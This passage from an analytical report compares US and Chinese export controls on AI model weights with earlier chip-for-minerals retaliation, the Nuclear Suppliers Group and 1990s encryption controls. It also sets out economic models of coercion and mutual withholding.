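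Retaliation against the United States is another possible motive. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) reported that Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, had warned that the draft showed how fragile the two countries' trade truce was and that Washington might soon respond with its own restrictions. Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics was calmer, noting that in most cases an export control is not a ban. Rong's article also describes the list as a bargaining chip for international talks on AI governance.

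The details of the draft fit the Manus explanation best. Registration applies when a technology's owner or controller becomes foreign, as would have happened in the Meta deal, and has little to do with publishing weights. The timing also makes it less likely that the draft was simply retaliation for the June order against Anthropic. Record China's *Countering the U.S., Chinese Think Tank Publishes List of 63 Export-Controlled Technologies* (2026) reports that Chinese researchers proposed a list of 63 controlled technologies, modeled on the American system, ten days before that order. The list shows that rivalry with Washington was part of the background, but not that any one American measure prompted the draft.

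Beijing could have hurt American companies by restricting open weights. *中国大模型的集体隐形出海* (王, 2026), a commentary on Chinese models abroad, describes how the coding company Cursor, the legal AI company Harvey and Thomson Reuters moved from closed American models to Chinese open ones. The draft does not interrupt their supply, but officials could easily cut off new releases later by replacing the automatic licence with an ordinary one.

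Beijing has good reasons not to do this yet. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argued two months before the draft that the government had not decided how to balance openness against control. Open releases bring Chinese companies attention, investment and talent, and they undercut expensive American models. They also let foreigners run the models on their own chips, which helps when Chinese companies are short of chips. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* adds that once a model's weights are public, Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to it directly, which weakens Nvidia's hold on AI software.

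Webster doubted that fear of dissidents would change the government's mind, because it already watches the Chinese internet closely and the best models need very expensive hardware. He thought hacking was a likelier trigger. A joint American and British assessment had found that the hacking abilities of the top Chinese models lagged significantly. If that gap closes, Beijing's main safety argument will apply to the models that Chinese companies now publish.

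### The American and Chinese approaches compared

China's draft regulates who holds the weight files and where, but exempts access to the models. The US Diffusion Rule did the same for closed models. The US order in June also covered access.

| | US: AI Diffusion Rule | US: June 2026 letter | China: Announcement No. 48 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Status in early December 2026 | Never enforced; rescinded on 19 November | Withdrawn on 30 June | Draft list; registration in force since 16 October |
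| Models covered | Closed models above 10²⁶ training operations | Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | Unpublished models that meet a compute, size or ranking test, or that learned from important or core data |
| Giving a foreign company the weights | Licence, except for companies from listed countries that store them securely | Licence | Licence; ban for models trained on core data |
| Developer's own servers abroad | No licence for American developers with secure storage, outside Macau and arms-embargoed countries | No separate rule | Automatic licence |
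| Publishing the weights | Exempt | Not at issue, since both models were closed | Automatic licence before release; exempt afterwards |
| Hosted access | No new restriction | Licence for every foreign user | Outside the controls |
| Who decides whether a model is covered | The exporter, or the bureau on request | The Commerce Department, by naming it | The exporter |

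## How did earlier rounds of export controls between rivals turn out?

China's list of controlled AI technologies is still a draft, and the American order against Anthropic lasted eighteen days, so neither can show how mutual restriction works out over several years. Two older cases of export controls can. In one, the United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since 2022, and China has retaliated by restricting exports of minerals that American factories need. In the other, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the 1970s to limit their nuclear exports to other countries.

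### Chips against minerals, 2022 to 2024

The exchange began on 7 October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) started requiring licences to send China advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The table pairs each main American move since then with the Chinese measure that followed. Some pairings are based on timing, because the Chinese commerce ministry has often said its controls are not aimed at any country.

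| American move | Chinese reply | Delay | Measured effect of the reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 October 2022: licences for AI chips and chipmaking machines | 3 July 2023: licences for gallium and germanium | 269 days | Exports of both metals fell to zero in August 2023, then partly recovered |
| 17 October 2023: tighter chip limits | 20 October 2023: licences for graphite | 3 days | Small; South Korean battery makers soon got licences |
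| 2 December 2024: limits on memory chips, 140 companies blacklisted | 3 December 2024: ban on sending gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | 1 day | Antimony reached American buyers through Thailand and Mexico |
| 4 February 2025: extra 10% tariff takes effect | 4 February 2025: licences for tungsten, bismuth and three other metals | None | Bismuth prices outside China rose several-fold within weeks |
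| 2 April 2025: tariffs on most of the world | 4 April 2025: licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them | 2 days | Magnet exports in May were 74% below a year earlier |
| 29 September 2025: limits extended to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies | 9 October 2025: much wider rare-earth controls | 10 days | Most never took effect |
| 16 November 2026: limits on remote use of chips | None by early December, only a threat | | |

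China took almost nine months to respond with export controls of its own, on gallium and germanium. In the meantime it complained to the World Trade Organization and barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying chips from the American company Micron. The gallium and germanium rule came three days after the Netherlands, under American pressure, published its own limits on exports of chipmaking machines. China produced about 98% of the world's raw gallium, which is used in radar and fast electronics, and most of its germanium, which is used in fibre optics and night-vision lenses. The rule required exporters to apply for licences and did not ban exports outright, but China granted no licences in the first month, and shipments stopped.

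Later replies came within days. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the limits on chip exports after Nvidia designed slightly slower chips that fell just under them. Beijing announced its graphite rule three days later, which left so little time for drafting that officials probably had the rule ready and were waiting for an occasion.

The December 2024 round was harsher on both sides. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* claimed American authority over more chipmaking machines built abroad. China answered with its first ban on mineral exports to name the United States, and forbade companies in other countries from passing the minerals on to American buyers. The ban changed little for gallium and germanium, since Chinese customs had recorded no direct shipments of either to the United States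 in the first ten months of 2024.

Antimony, which is used in flame retardants and ammunition, was a better test. The United States imported about 3,800 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico between December 2024 and April 2025, more than in nearly the previous three years combined, according to American customs data. American buyers still got antimony, but its price had more than tripled during 2024.

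The American chip controls also had mixed results. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which wants tighter controls, reports that one restriction clearly held. Since 2019 the Dutch government has kept the most advanced chip-printing machines out of China, and China still can't make 5-nanometre chips at scale. American officials estimated that Huawei could produce no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025.

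Officials restricted only some buyers of the next-best printing machines, and Chinese firms bought as many as they could. China's share of the Dutch manufacturer ASML's sales of these machines rose from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024. In 2024 alone, Chinese buyers spent $38 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment. Some Chinese firms also got around the rules by deception. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC made nearly three million chip components for a Chinese design company, Sophgo, which passed them to Huawei.

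A slow or partial control therefore gives buyers time to stockpile. Stockpiling machines costs billions, but weights only have to be downloaded and stored. Foreign users who expect Beijing to tighten its list can save every Chinese model that is public before the final version appears, and the draft exempts all of them.

### Rare earths and the truce

In April 2025, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths used in heat-resistant magnets for electric motors, missiles and hard drives. China made about 90% of the world's rare-earth magnets, and carmakers held small stocks. Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week in May, and several European parts makers stopped production lines. The disruption was faster and more visible than any caused by the gallium controls.

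Washington also tightened its controls. On 9 April it told Nvidia to get a licence before selling China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge. On 12 May, after talks in Geneva, the two governments agreed to cut their tariffs for 90 days. The next day, the Commerce Department warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips might break American export law. American officials complained that China was still slow to license magnet exports, and in late May they held up sales to China of chip-design software, aircraft-engine parts and ethane.

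A deal followed in June. China agreed to speed up magnet licences and the United States lifted the restrictions it had imposed in May. By August, Chinese magnet exports were back at their earlier level.

This pattern recurred on a larger scale in the autumn. After another round of talks in Madrid, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promised that Washington would add no new technology restrictions, according to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. Two weeks later, BIS issued the affiliates rule, which extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to any subsidiary they owned at least half of. The newsletter's author couldn't tell whether American agencies were pursuing conflicting aims. China's commerce ministry condemned the rule about an hour after its announcement.

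China replied on 9 October, the first working day after a national holiday. It issued seven announcements that tightened export controls on rare earths, lithium batteries, synthetic diamonds and other goods, and blacklisted 14 foreign entities. One was TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart and had revealed foreign components in Huawei's chips. The next day, President Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff on Chinese goods, and the S&P 500 fell 2.7%.

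Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed on a truce. The United States suspended the affiliates rule for a year from 10 November (Federal Register, 2025). China also paused its October controls for a year, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Most were due to start on 8 November or 1 December. China also suspended its ban on sending gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

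The American and Chinese governments each bargained once the other had cut off a product their own companies could not replace within months. Chinese AI companies wanted Nvidia chips, and American carmakers could not build motors without magnets. Earlier Chinese retaliation had mainly raised the price of obscure metals and did not lead to a deal.

In both deals, each side mostly gave up its latest measures and kept the older ones. The chip controls of 2022 to 2024 and the licence requirement for the seven rare earths stayed in place. Trade between the two countries was more restricted after the truce than before the first move.

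### How each side copied the other's legal tools

China modelled its October 2025 controls largely on American rules, as a comparison by Geopolitechs showed. The most ambitious, Announcement No. 61, applied to goods made outside China. A foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain products if Chinese rare-earth items made up at least 0.1% of their value. For a German component worth €10,000, €10 of Chinese magnet material would have been enough. The United States has long had similar rules, though usually with much higher thresholds.

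The announcement also covered rare-earth products that foreigners made with Chinese technology, even if they used no Chinese ore. This is the foreign direct product rule, which the AI Diffusion Rule had applied to weights. Several other parts had American models:

- Restrictions on a blacklisted company reached subsidiaries that it owned by half or more, as in the affiliates rule ten days earlier.
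- Chinese citizens and companies could not help foreign rare-earth producers without a licence, much as BIS had limited what Americans could do for Chinese chip factories.
- Officials would review case by case any exports for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, or for AI with potential military uses. These categories closely follow American ones.

Beijing had also written privately to South Korean manufacturers after the April 2025 controls, telling them not to send American military contractors any equipment that contained Chinese heavy rare earths, according to South Korean press reports that Geopolitechs cites. These letters worked much like the is-informed letters that BIS sends to American companies.

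Washington had fewer Chinese rules to copy, since it had invented most of the legal tools itself. But when it held up sales of design software and engine parts in May 2025, it was using the method that had worked for Beijing with magnets, delaying approval for goods it had not banned. The two countries also began charging port fees on each other's ships on the same day, 14 October 2025.

China may have copied American controls on AI models too, since its draft list uses the same compute threshold as the Diffusion Rule. Unlike the American rule, the draft does not claim authority over models that foreigners build from Chinese weights. If Beijing added that claim, a company in Berlin that fine-tuned a Chinese model might need Chinese permission to sell the result abroad. The claim would be hard to enforce against companies with no business in China, but it would affect the many developers who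 build on Chinese models.

### The truce in 2026

Washington loosened one chip control soon after the truce. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that it would refuse licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200, a generation behind the best. Shipments to China could not exceed half the volume sold to American users, and every chip had to pass through a laboratory in the United States, a step that let the government collect a 25% tariff (Tang and Tran, *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, 2026). Some researchers thought China could buy just under a million H200s on those terms, more than twice what its own factories would make that year.

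This time Beijing reportedly approved only some purchases and required companies to buy Chinese chips as well, in a ratio of 70 to 30. The House committee reports that the approvals for Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance could bring in more than 400,000 chips. The United States was thus limiting Nvidia's sales while China limited its own companies' purchases. Tang and Tran argue that each new American condition gives China another reason to switch to its own chips, which shortens the time American controls have any leverage.

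Both governments kept issuing new measures during the truce. On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that its chip restrictions apply to Chinese companies' subsidiaries worldwide, according to the legal note *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026). On 5 August, China tightened export controls on drones, opened a security review of imported printers and copiers, and put six American entities on its countermeasure list. China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026) described these measures as a response to a series of American restrictions on Chinese companies. In October, the American government ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products, and China Economic Net's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reported Beijing's protest.

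The truce survived all this. On 23 September, Bessent announced a two-month extension, to 10 January 2027, to see whether the two sides could reach a bigger agreement. He said China had kept its promise to buy soybeans but was falling short on other farm goods (*US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026)).

China put the truce extension into effect on 9 November. *China extends US trade truce by two months* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reported that China's October 2025 mineral controls, a 24% tariff on American goods, special port fees and measures against 27 American companies all remain suspended. Ma (2026) reported in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* that Washington extended its own suspensions, including that of the affiliates rule.

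The two governments had also proposed a $60 billion package of mutual tariff cuts in September but had not finalised it. American courts have struck down the tariffs Trump imposed under emergency powers, and Beijing warned that it would adjust its own if he replaced them under another law.

### The remote-access rule

A week after China extended the truce, BIS announced a new rule on remote access to chips, which took effect on 19 November. The earlier chip controls depended on where a chip went and who owned it, so a Chinese company could still rent time on Nvidia chips in someone else's data centre in Malaysia. According to the House committee, ByteDance was reportedly doing this with about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, in a project worth more than $2.5 billion.

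The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a significant amount of computing to a company with its headquarters in China. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

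- one H200: 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 units
- the threshold: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

About 760 H200s would be plenty for running a large open model, but few for training one. A B200 counts as about 36,000 units, so ByteDance's reported project is more than a hundred times the threshold. Linked data centres count together, which makes it harder to split the work among smaller sites.

Data centres that already serve Chinese customers on this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security will review applications case by case. It also now requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that they will be diverted. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they report their shipments. The remote-access restriction does not apply to commercial recommendation systems, so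 ByteDance can keep using rented chips to choose videos for TikTok's users.

Beijing protested the next day. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) quoted the foreign ministry accusing Washington of economic coercion and of applying its laws outside its borders. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry would take countermeasures if Washington persisted.

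Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect. They were friendly in public but left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Analysts quoted in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) thought Trump had gained little from three meetings that year, while Xi had strengthened his position.

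By early December, China had not announced a countermeasure to the rule. It had replied within ten days to the 2025 affiliates rule, which also came shortly after trade talks. Beijing may be holding back because it still benefits from the truce. It could also be waiting to see how BIS handles the licence applications, or saving a reply for the negotiations over what happens after 10 January. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to a BIS (2026) press release, so it was probably not a bureaucratic accident. Bessent, who runs the Treasury, had negotiated the truce.

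### Parallel restraint: the Nuclear Suppliers Group

In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor. Canada had supplied the reactor for peaceful purposes, and the United States had supplied the heavy water it needed to operate. The test showed that a country could use imported civilian equipment to make a bomb. In 1975 the United States, the Soviet Union and five other exporters (Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan) began meeting privately in London, and they became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. By 1977 the group had fifteen members and had agreed on common guidelines, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published in 1978.

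The guidelines listed reactors, fuel and other equipment. Before exporting anything on the list, a member would ask the buyer to promise not to use it for explosives, to accept IAEA inspections and to guard it properly. Members would also show restraint in selling plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium, the two technologies most directly useful for making a bomb.

The United States and the Soviet Union could agree to restrict nuclear exports because neither was using the controls to weaken the other. Both already had thousands of warheads, neither needed the other's reactors, and both feared new nuclear powers. The Soviet Union had helped China's nuclear programme until about 1960, and by 1964 China was a hostile nuclear power on its border. It also feared a West German bomb. American officials were worried about their allies' exports, because France had agreed to sell plutonium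 plants to Pakistan and South Korea, and West Germany had agreed to sell Brazil a complete fuel cycle.

Each exporter also had a commercial reason to want common rules, because one that insisted on inspections could lose the sale to one that did not. The governments did not have to trust each other very much, because the guidelines were voluntary and each applied them through its own licensing. IAEA inspectors could check whether buyers kept their promises. The 1970 Non-Proliferation Treaty had already committed both superpowers to the general aim of preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

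This cooperation did not require good relations. Throughout the period, the United States and its allies maintained a separate embargo on advanced technology for the Soviet bloc. American and Soviet officials kept consulting on proliferation even in the early 1980s, when relations were at their worst in twenty years.

The guidelines had mixed results. South Korea cancelled its order for a French plutonium plant in 1976, and France pulled out of a similar project in Pakistan in 1978, though direct American pressure probably mattered more than the guidelines. West Germany went ahead with its nuclear deal with Brazil. Pakistan switched to enriching uranium and bought centrifuge parts from European companies. Many of the parts were not on the control list, so the companies could sell them. France and West Germany also blocked a proposal to require buyers to open all their nuclear sites to inspection.

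The group then stopped meeting for more than a decade. It met again in 1991, after the Gulf War, when inspectors in Iraq were uncovering a secret weapons programme that had relied on imported industrial equipment. In 1992 members extended the controls to equipment with both civilian and nuclear uses, and made inspection of all of a buyer's nuclear sites a condition of sale.

Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group have also bent its rules for friendly countries. Russia sold reactors to India, the United States won India an exemption in 2008, and China, which joined in 2004, kept building reactors in Pakistan. Still, only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than the fifteen or more that President Kennedy feared in 1963. Alliances and the Non-Proliferation Treaty deserve much of the credit, so the group's own contribution is hard to measure.

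### Which of these features do weights share?

| Feature | Chips and minerals | Nuclear exports | Model weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who the controls are aimed at | The rival | Other countries | Mostly all foreigners, including the rival |
| What the rival loses | Inputs it cannot quickly replace | Almost nothing | American companies would lose new Chinese open models; Chinese companies would lose little |
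| A danger both governments fear | None that drove the controls | More countries with the bomb | Criminals with strong hacking tools |
| Can the exporter restore or withdraw supply? | Yes, both | Partly, through fuel and spare parts | It can restart releases but not recall files |
| Can outsiders check compliance? | Roughly, from customs data | Yes, through inspections | For public releases only |
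| Who can supply the good | A few companies, or mainly China for some minerals | A small group of states | Mainly the two rivals at the frontier, many others below it |

The dangers officials cite for model weights are most like those of nuclear exports, since both governments have named misuse by third parties as a reason for control. Each could therefore justify limits on its most dangerous models without treating the other as the target. Their countries are among the very few that supply frontier models, so the two governments could do much of what took fifteen governments for nuclear exports in the 1970s, though less capable models would remain available from elsewhere.

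The United States and China are unlikely to strike a 2025-style bargain over weights alone, because China has more to withhold. American companies use Chinese open models, and China could stop publishing new ones. The best American models are already closed, and Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer them in China. A government that wants to retaliate over weights would more likely restrict chips or minerals, which can do more damage. A Chinese limit on open models could therefore lead to another magnet shortage.

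Verification is the largest obstacle to copying the nuclear approach, because inspectors can't count private copies of a file the way they count fuel rods. The two governments could still check whether each other's companies were publishing models above an agreed level of ability, since everyone can see a public release.

They also lack a forum for agreeing on one. In September 2026 Bessent discussed a formal AI dialogue with Chinese leaders, including a communications channel for serious AI incidents, and a further meeting in Shenzhen in November. The agenda did not cover exports. The London talks of 1975 started after India's test had shown every supplier the same danger. The nearest equivalent for AI, the alarm over Fable 5's hacking ability in June 2026, led Washington to act alone, and its order applied to both allies and rivals.

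## What does economics predict when both sides withhold?

An export control hurts its target more than the country that imposes it when the target depends heavily on the good, has no close substitute and would need years to make its own. When two rivals withhold the same good, each removes the nearest substitute for the other's version, so the biggest losers may be countries that had been buying from both. This rests on theory and on evidence from controls on other goods, because no control on weights has lasted long enough for anyone to measure its effects.

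### Dependence as a source of power

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman studied how Germany had arranged its trade with its neighbours between the wars. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, summarise his argument as showing that both sides can gain from trade without gaining equally. Germany and its neighbours both gained, but the neighbours would have lost more if the trade had stopped, and Germany could use the difference to extract concessions.

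*International Power* (2025), a working paper by the economists Ernest Liu and David Yang, measures a country's leverage over a trading partner by how much the partner imports from it in each sector, with more weight on sectors where buyers find it hard to switch. Because the partner can threaten to retaliate, a country's power over it depends on the difference between the two countries' leverage. Liu and Yang found that China has outsized influence over its trading partners and the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest, according to Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025).

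For weights alone, this balance also favors China, which has more to withhold. But American companies can switch to other models, so China's advantage is small.

### When both sides retaliate

Tariffs are the best-studied way for two countries to restrict trade with each other. A country large enough to move world prices can gain from a tariff, because foreign sellers lower their prices to keep selling there. *The Economics of Tariffs* (Ossa and Redding, 2026) explains that when every large country does this, the price gains largely cancel out, and all of them lose because they make goods at home that they used to buy more cheaply abroad.

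Suppose two countries each produce two units of the good they export and one of the good they import, and consumers spend half their income on each good.

- With free trade, each country consumes 1.5 units of each good.
- If each government sets the tariff that suits it best, given the other's tariff, both end up at about 41%. Consumers are then as well off as if they had 1.48 units of each.
- With no trade at all, they are as well off as with 1.41 units of each.

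The tariff war destroys about a quarter of the gains from trade, and a complete ban on both sides destroys all of them.

A country can gain from a tariff even after others retaliate. Johnson complained in *International Trade and Economic Growth* that economists often overlook this possibility. Syropoulos (2002) writes in *Optimum Tariffs and Retaliation Revisited* that Johnson had shown a country wins a tariff war if its power in world trade is large enough relative to its opponent's. The United States and China are probably too evenly matched for either to count on winning.

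A country can win a tariff war by getting better prices on the trade that continues, but a government that bans an export gets no better price, because it has stopped selling. Any benefit from the ban has to come from something else, such as keeping a dangerous capability from an enemy or forcing a concession.

### Chokepoints, and a formula for the damage

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argued in 2019 that a state's position in a network can also give it power. Payments and data pass through a few hubs, and a government with authority over a hub can watch the traffic or cut a rival off. They called the second power the chokepoint effect. The usual example is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. The United States regularly presses SWIFT to join its financial sanctions.

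A hosted AI model gives its home government both of these powers. A developer that publishes weights gives up both.

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025), in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*, worked out how much such a cut-off costs. In their model, a dominant country, or hegemon, threatens to withhold the inputs it controls from a smaller one unless the smaller country does something it would rather not do. The smaller country gives in only if compliance costs it less than losing the inputs. The hegemon's power is therefore equal to the damage it can threaten:

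loss = β ÷ (σ − 1) × ln(1 ÷ (1 − Ω))

- Ω is the share of the target's spending that goes on the inputs it would lose.
- σ measures how easily the target can replace them with other inputs. At σ = 3, a 1% rise in an input's relative price cuts its relative use by about 3%.
- β, which is below 1, measures how strongly output responds to inputs.

Suppose a country spends 5% of its budget on the inputs, and β is 1. At σ = 9, losing the inputs reduces its consumption by about 0.6%. The loss is 2.6% at σ = 3 and 10% at σ = 1.5. If σ is 1 or less, production stops. Carmakers without Chinese magnets were close to that for a few weeks in 2025.

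σ depends on how long a target has to find a replacement. A factory that can't change suppliers in five weeks may manage it in five years. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) assumes that firms that have lost an input can rearrange their purchases but can't build a new industry from scratch. Under that assumption, a country that wants a domestic alternative has to build it before the threat comes.

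The target's loss also grows faster than the hegemon's market share. Clayton and colleagues write that leverage "dissipates rapidly" when the hegemon controls 85% of an input rather than 95%. Their formula gives a milder result. The loss falls by a bit more than a third between those two shares, if the share of the target's total spending that goes on that kind of input stays fixed. The loss falls fastest as an alternative supplier gains its first few points of market share. It halves when that supplier grows from 1% of the market to 10%, and growth from 10% to 20% removes another 30% of what remains.

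Russia is one of their examples. After it seized Crimea in 2014, it developed its own payment system and connected to Chinese ones. This helps explain why the 2022 financial sanctions hurt it less than many expected.

Other countries can see this coming and prepare. In Clayton and colleagues' simplest model, a payment service becomes more useful as more countries join it. Each government expects the hegemon to use the service to extract everything the country gains from it, so it bans the service and subsidises a domestic version. All of these countries end up worse off than if no country had been able to coerce the others. The hegemon also loses, because nobody depends on it any more. It can do better by committing in advance, for example through an international organisation, to demand less.

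The model predicts complete fragmentation under extreme assumptions, but its more general version predicts only a tendency in that direction. The model also has a single hegemon, and Clayton and colleagues list models of several competing hegemons among the work economists still have to do. The theory is therefore least useful for predicting what happens when two hegemons withhold at once.

Their models also describe threats that a government would drop in return for a concession. They count the AI Diffusion Rule as an example, but American officials mainly wanted to keep the weights of powerful models away from certain countries, whatever those countries offered. Market share and substitutes still matter for such a control, but its success depends on whether the target gets the capability, and a target can suffer a large economic loss and still develop that capability itself.

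### What controls have cost their authors

The New York Fed's *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of what American technology controls cost American companies. It followed American suppliers whose Chinese customers the Commerce Department had put on its lists of restricted companies. It compared each supplier's share price around the announcement with the price expected without it. Prices moved normally in the ten days before an announcement and fell soon after, so the listings probably caused the fall.

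The suppliers lost a total of $130 billion in market value. Their profits and employment also fell, and later versions of the study found that they borrowed less from banks. The fall in share prices reflects the losses investors expected, which can differ from the companies' actual losses. The figure also excludes any gain in national security, the purpose of the controls.

Crosignani and colleagues also found that suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers that were not on any list, but found no sign that the suppliers moved their supply chains home or to friendly countries. Controls on weights could have a similar side effect, since a developer unsure who counts as a forbidden recipient may refuse everyone, as Anthropic did in June 2026.

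Ordinary investors bore some of the cost. Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli found in *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk* that mutual funds holding the suppliers' shares had lower and more volatile returns, and that fund managers responded by selling shares in companies that export to China.

Controls also encourage their targets to invent. Clayton and colleagues used language models to read companies' earnings calls and analysts' reports, and found that Chinese firms responded to the American chip controls by spending more on research and development, though this doesn't show that the research succeeded.

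In 2010 China restricted exports of rare earths after a dispute with Japan, and the prices of some rose by as much as 4,500%, according to NDTV's *Harvard Study Says China's Rare Earth Restrictions Drive Innovation Abroad*. *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025) uses data from nearly 30,000 patents to study the response, comparing industries that rely heavily on rare earths with industries that use few. The heavy users produced more new rare-earth technology and, surprisingly, exported more.

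The explanation is that rare earths are hard to replace. When the price of an input with no good substitute rises, companies profit from inventions that get more out of each kilogram. Alfaro and colleagues estimated from the patent data how easily industries could replace rare earths, and the estimates supported this explanation. In their model of the world economy, the new technology made up for the welfare losses from the restrictions. In a summary for RIETI, a Japanese research institute, they add that Chinese industries gained nothing from their access to cheap rare earths.

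The magnet shortage of 2025 showed that companies still depended on China for rare earths, even though those inventions let them use the materials better. So even after an export control has spurred innovation for years, the country that imposed it may still be able to shut a foreign factory within weeks.

### The encryption controls of the 1990s

Unlike chips and minerals, which are physical goods, model weights are information. The closest precedent for restricting the export of information is the American effort to restrict strong encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it.

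A longer encryption key is harder to guess. A machine that tries a billion keys a second would get through every 40-bit key in about 18 minutes and every 56-bit key in a little over two years. Trying every 128-bit key would take far longer than the age of the universe. Until 1996, the State Department treated products with keys longer than 40 bits as munitions. The Clinton administration then moved non-military encryption to the Commerce Department, which allowed exports with keys of up to 56 bits if the maker planned to add "key recovery", according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*. Key recovery would have let the authorities get a copy of the key when they had a legal right to read a message.

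Americans could use any encryption they liked at home. But most companies did not want to pay for two versions of a product, so the export rules also influenced what Americans could buy, as the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* explains. An open-weight developer cannot limit a version to domestic users, because a public upload also reaches users abroad.

A control like this can only work if buyers can't get an equivalent from another country. Officials call this question foreign availability. For *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) searched the web, trade magazines and mailing lists and found 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 in a December 1997 survey. At least 167 of them used strong methods with keys longer than the 56-bit standard of the day. The researchers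 had bought or downloaded some foreign products over the years and judged them, on average, about as good as American ones.

Some foreign companies made money from the gap. The German company Brokat started by selling banks stronger encryption than they could get in American web browsers. By 1998 it had half of the European market for internet banking software, but encryption brought in no more than a tenth of its revenue. Baltimore Technologies, an Irish and British company, sold a program that sent traffic from weak export browsers through its own 128-bit encryption.

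Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry group, helped pay for the survey, and a count of products doesn't show how many people used them. In 1996, a study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency had found that American companies still dominated the world software market, that some foreign products were weaker than their labels suggested, and that customers had no way to check. The controls therefore probably kept some strong encryption out of foreign hands for a few years.

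In September 1999, three months after the survey came out, the administration announced that it would relax the encryption export controls. The rules that followed on 14 January 2000 still required government review before sale, reports after export and a licensing process for sales to foreign governments, militaries and countries of concern, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001). George Washington University's *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products* says only that the survey "arguably" helped bring about the change. Congress was also considering bills to loosen the controls, and software developers were challenging the controls in court as a breach of free speech (Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*).

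### Why weights are a different case

Foreign availability is much lower for the best AI models than it was for encryption. The methods behind strong encryption were public, a small company could build an encryption product, and by 1999 Estonia, Iceland and the Isle of Man had produced some. A frontier model needs thousands of advanced chips, and nearly all the developers that can train one are American or Chinese. Most buyers can turn to the other country's models if one of the two governments restricts weights, but not if both do.

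Suppose a country gets 45% of its AI models from the United States, 45% from China and 10% from elsewhere, and a cut-off ends all use of a supplier's models. Under Clayton and colleagues' formula, the damage from losing one of the two suppliers is ln(1 ÷ 0.55), or about 0.60. The damage from losing both is ln(1 ÷ 0.10), or about 2.30, which is nearly four times as much, although the country has lost only twice as many models. If the United States got a tenth of its models from China, the damage from a Chinese cut-off would be about 0.11. The two rivals would thus do each other much less harm than they would do to a country that relied on both.

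In practice the damage would be smaller and slower, because weights are not used up. Factories cut off from gallium ran down their stocks and then had to find more, but a company keeps the models it has already downloaded and loses access only to newer ones.

Export restrictions also affect developers differently from mining companies, because copying model weights costs almost nothing. A mining company that can't sell its gallium abroad can save money by producing less, or look for another buyer at a lower price. A developer has already paid for the training, so it saves almost nothing by withholding the weights, and it has no unsold stock to offer other buyers.

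An open developer's losses from withholding its weights depend on how it makes money. A developer like Moonshot would lose the fees that large foreign hosts pay for new models, but it could still sell hosted access. Publishing also brings users, and a model becomes more valuable as more people write tools for it and adapt chips to it. Clayton and colleagues describe the same effect in telecommunications. When the United States persuaded some European countries to reject Huawei's 5G equipment, the equipment became less attractive to countries that Washington could not pressure directly. A developer that stops publishing could similarly lose the benefits of wide adoption and might find them hard to win back.

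In the short run, however, the developer might earn more. Rival hosts could no longer offer its newest model, so some of their customers would have to buy access from the developer. China's draft list would allow such sales, though the developer's supply of chips would limit the gain.
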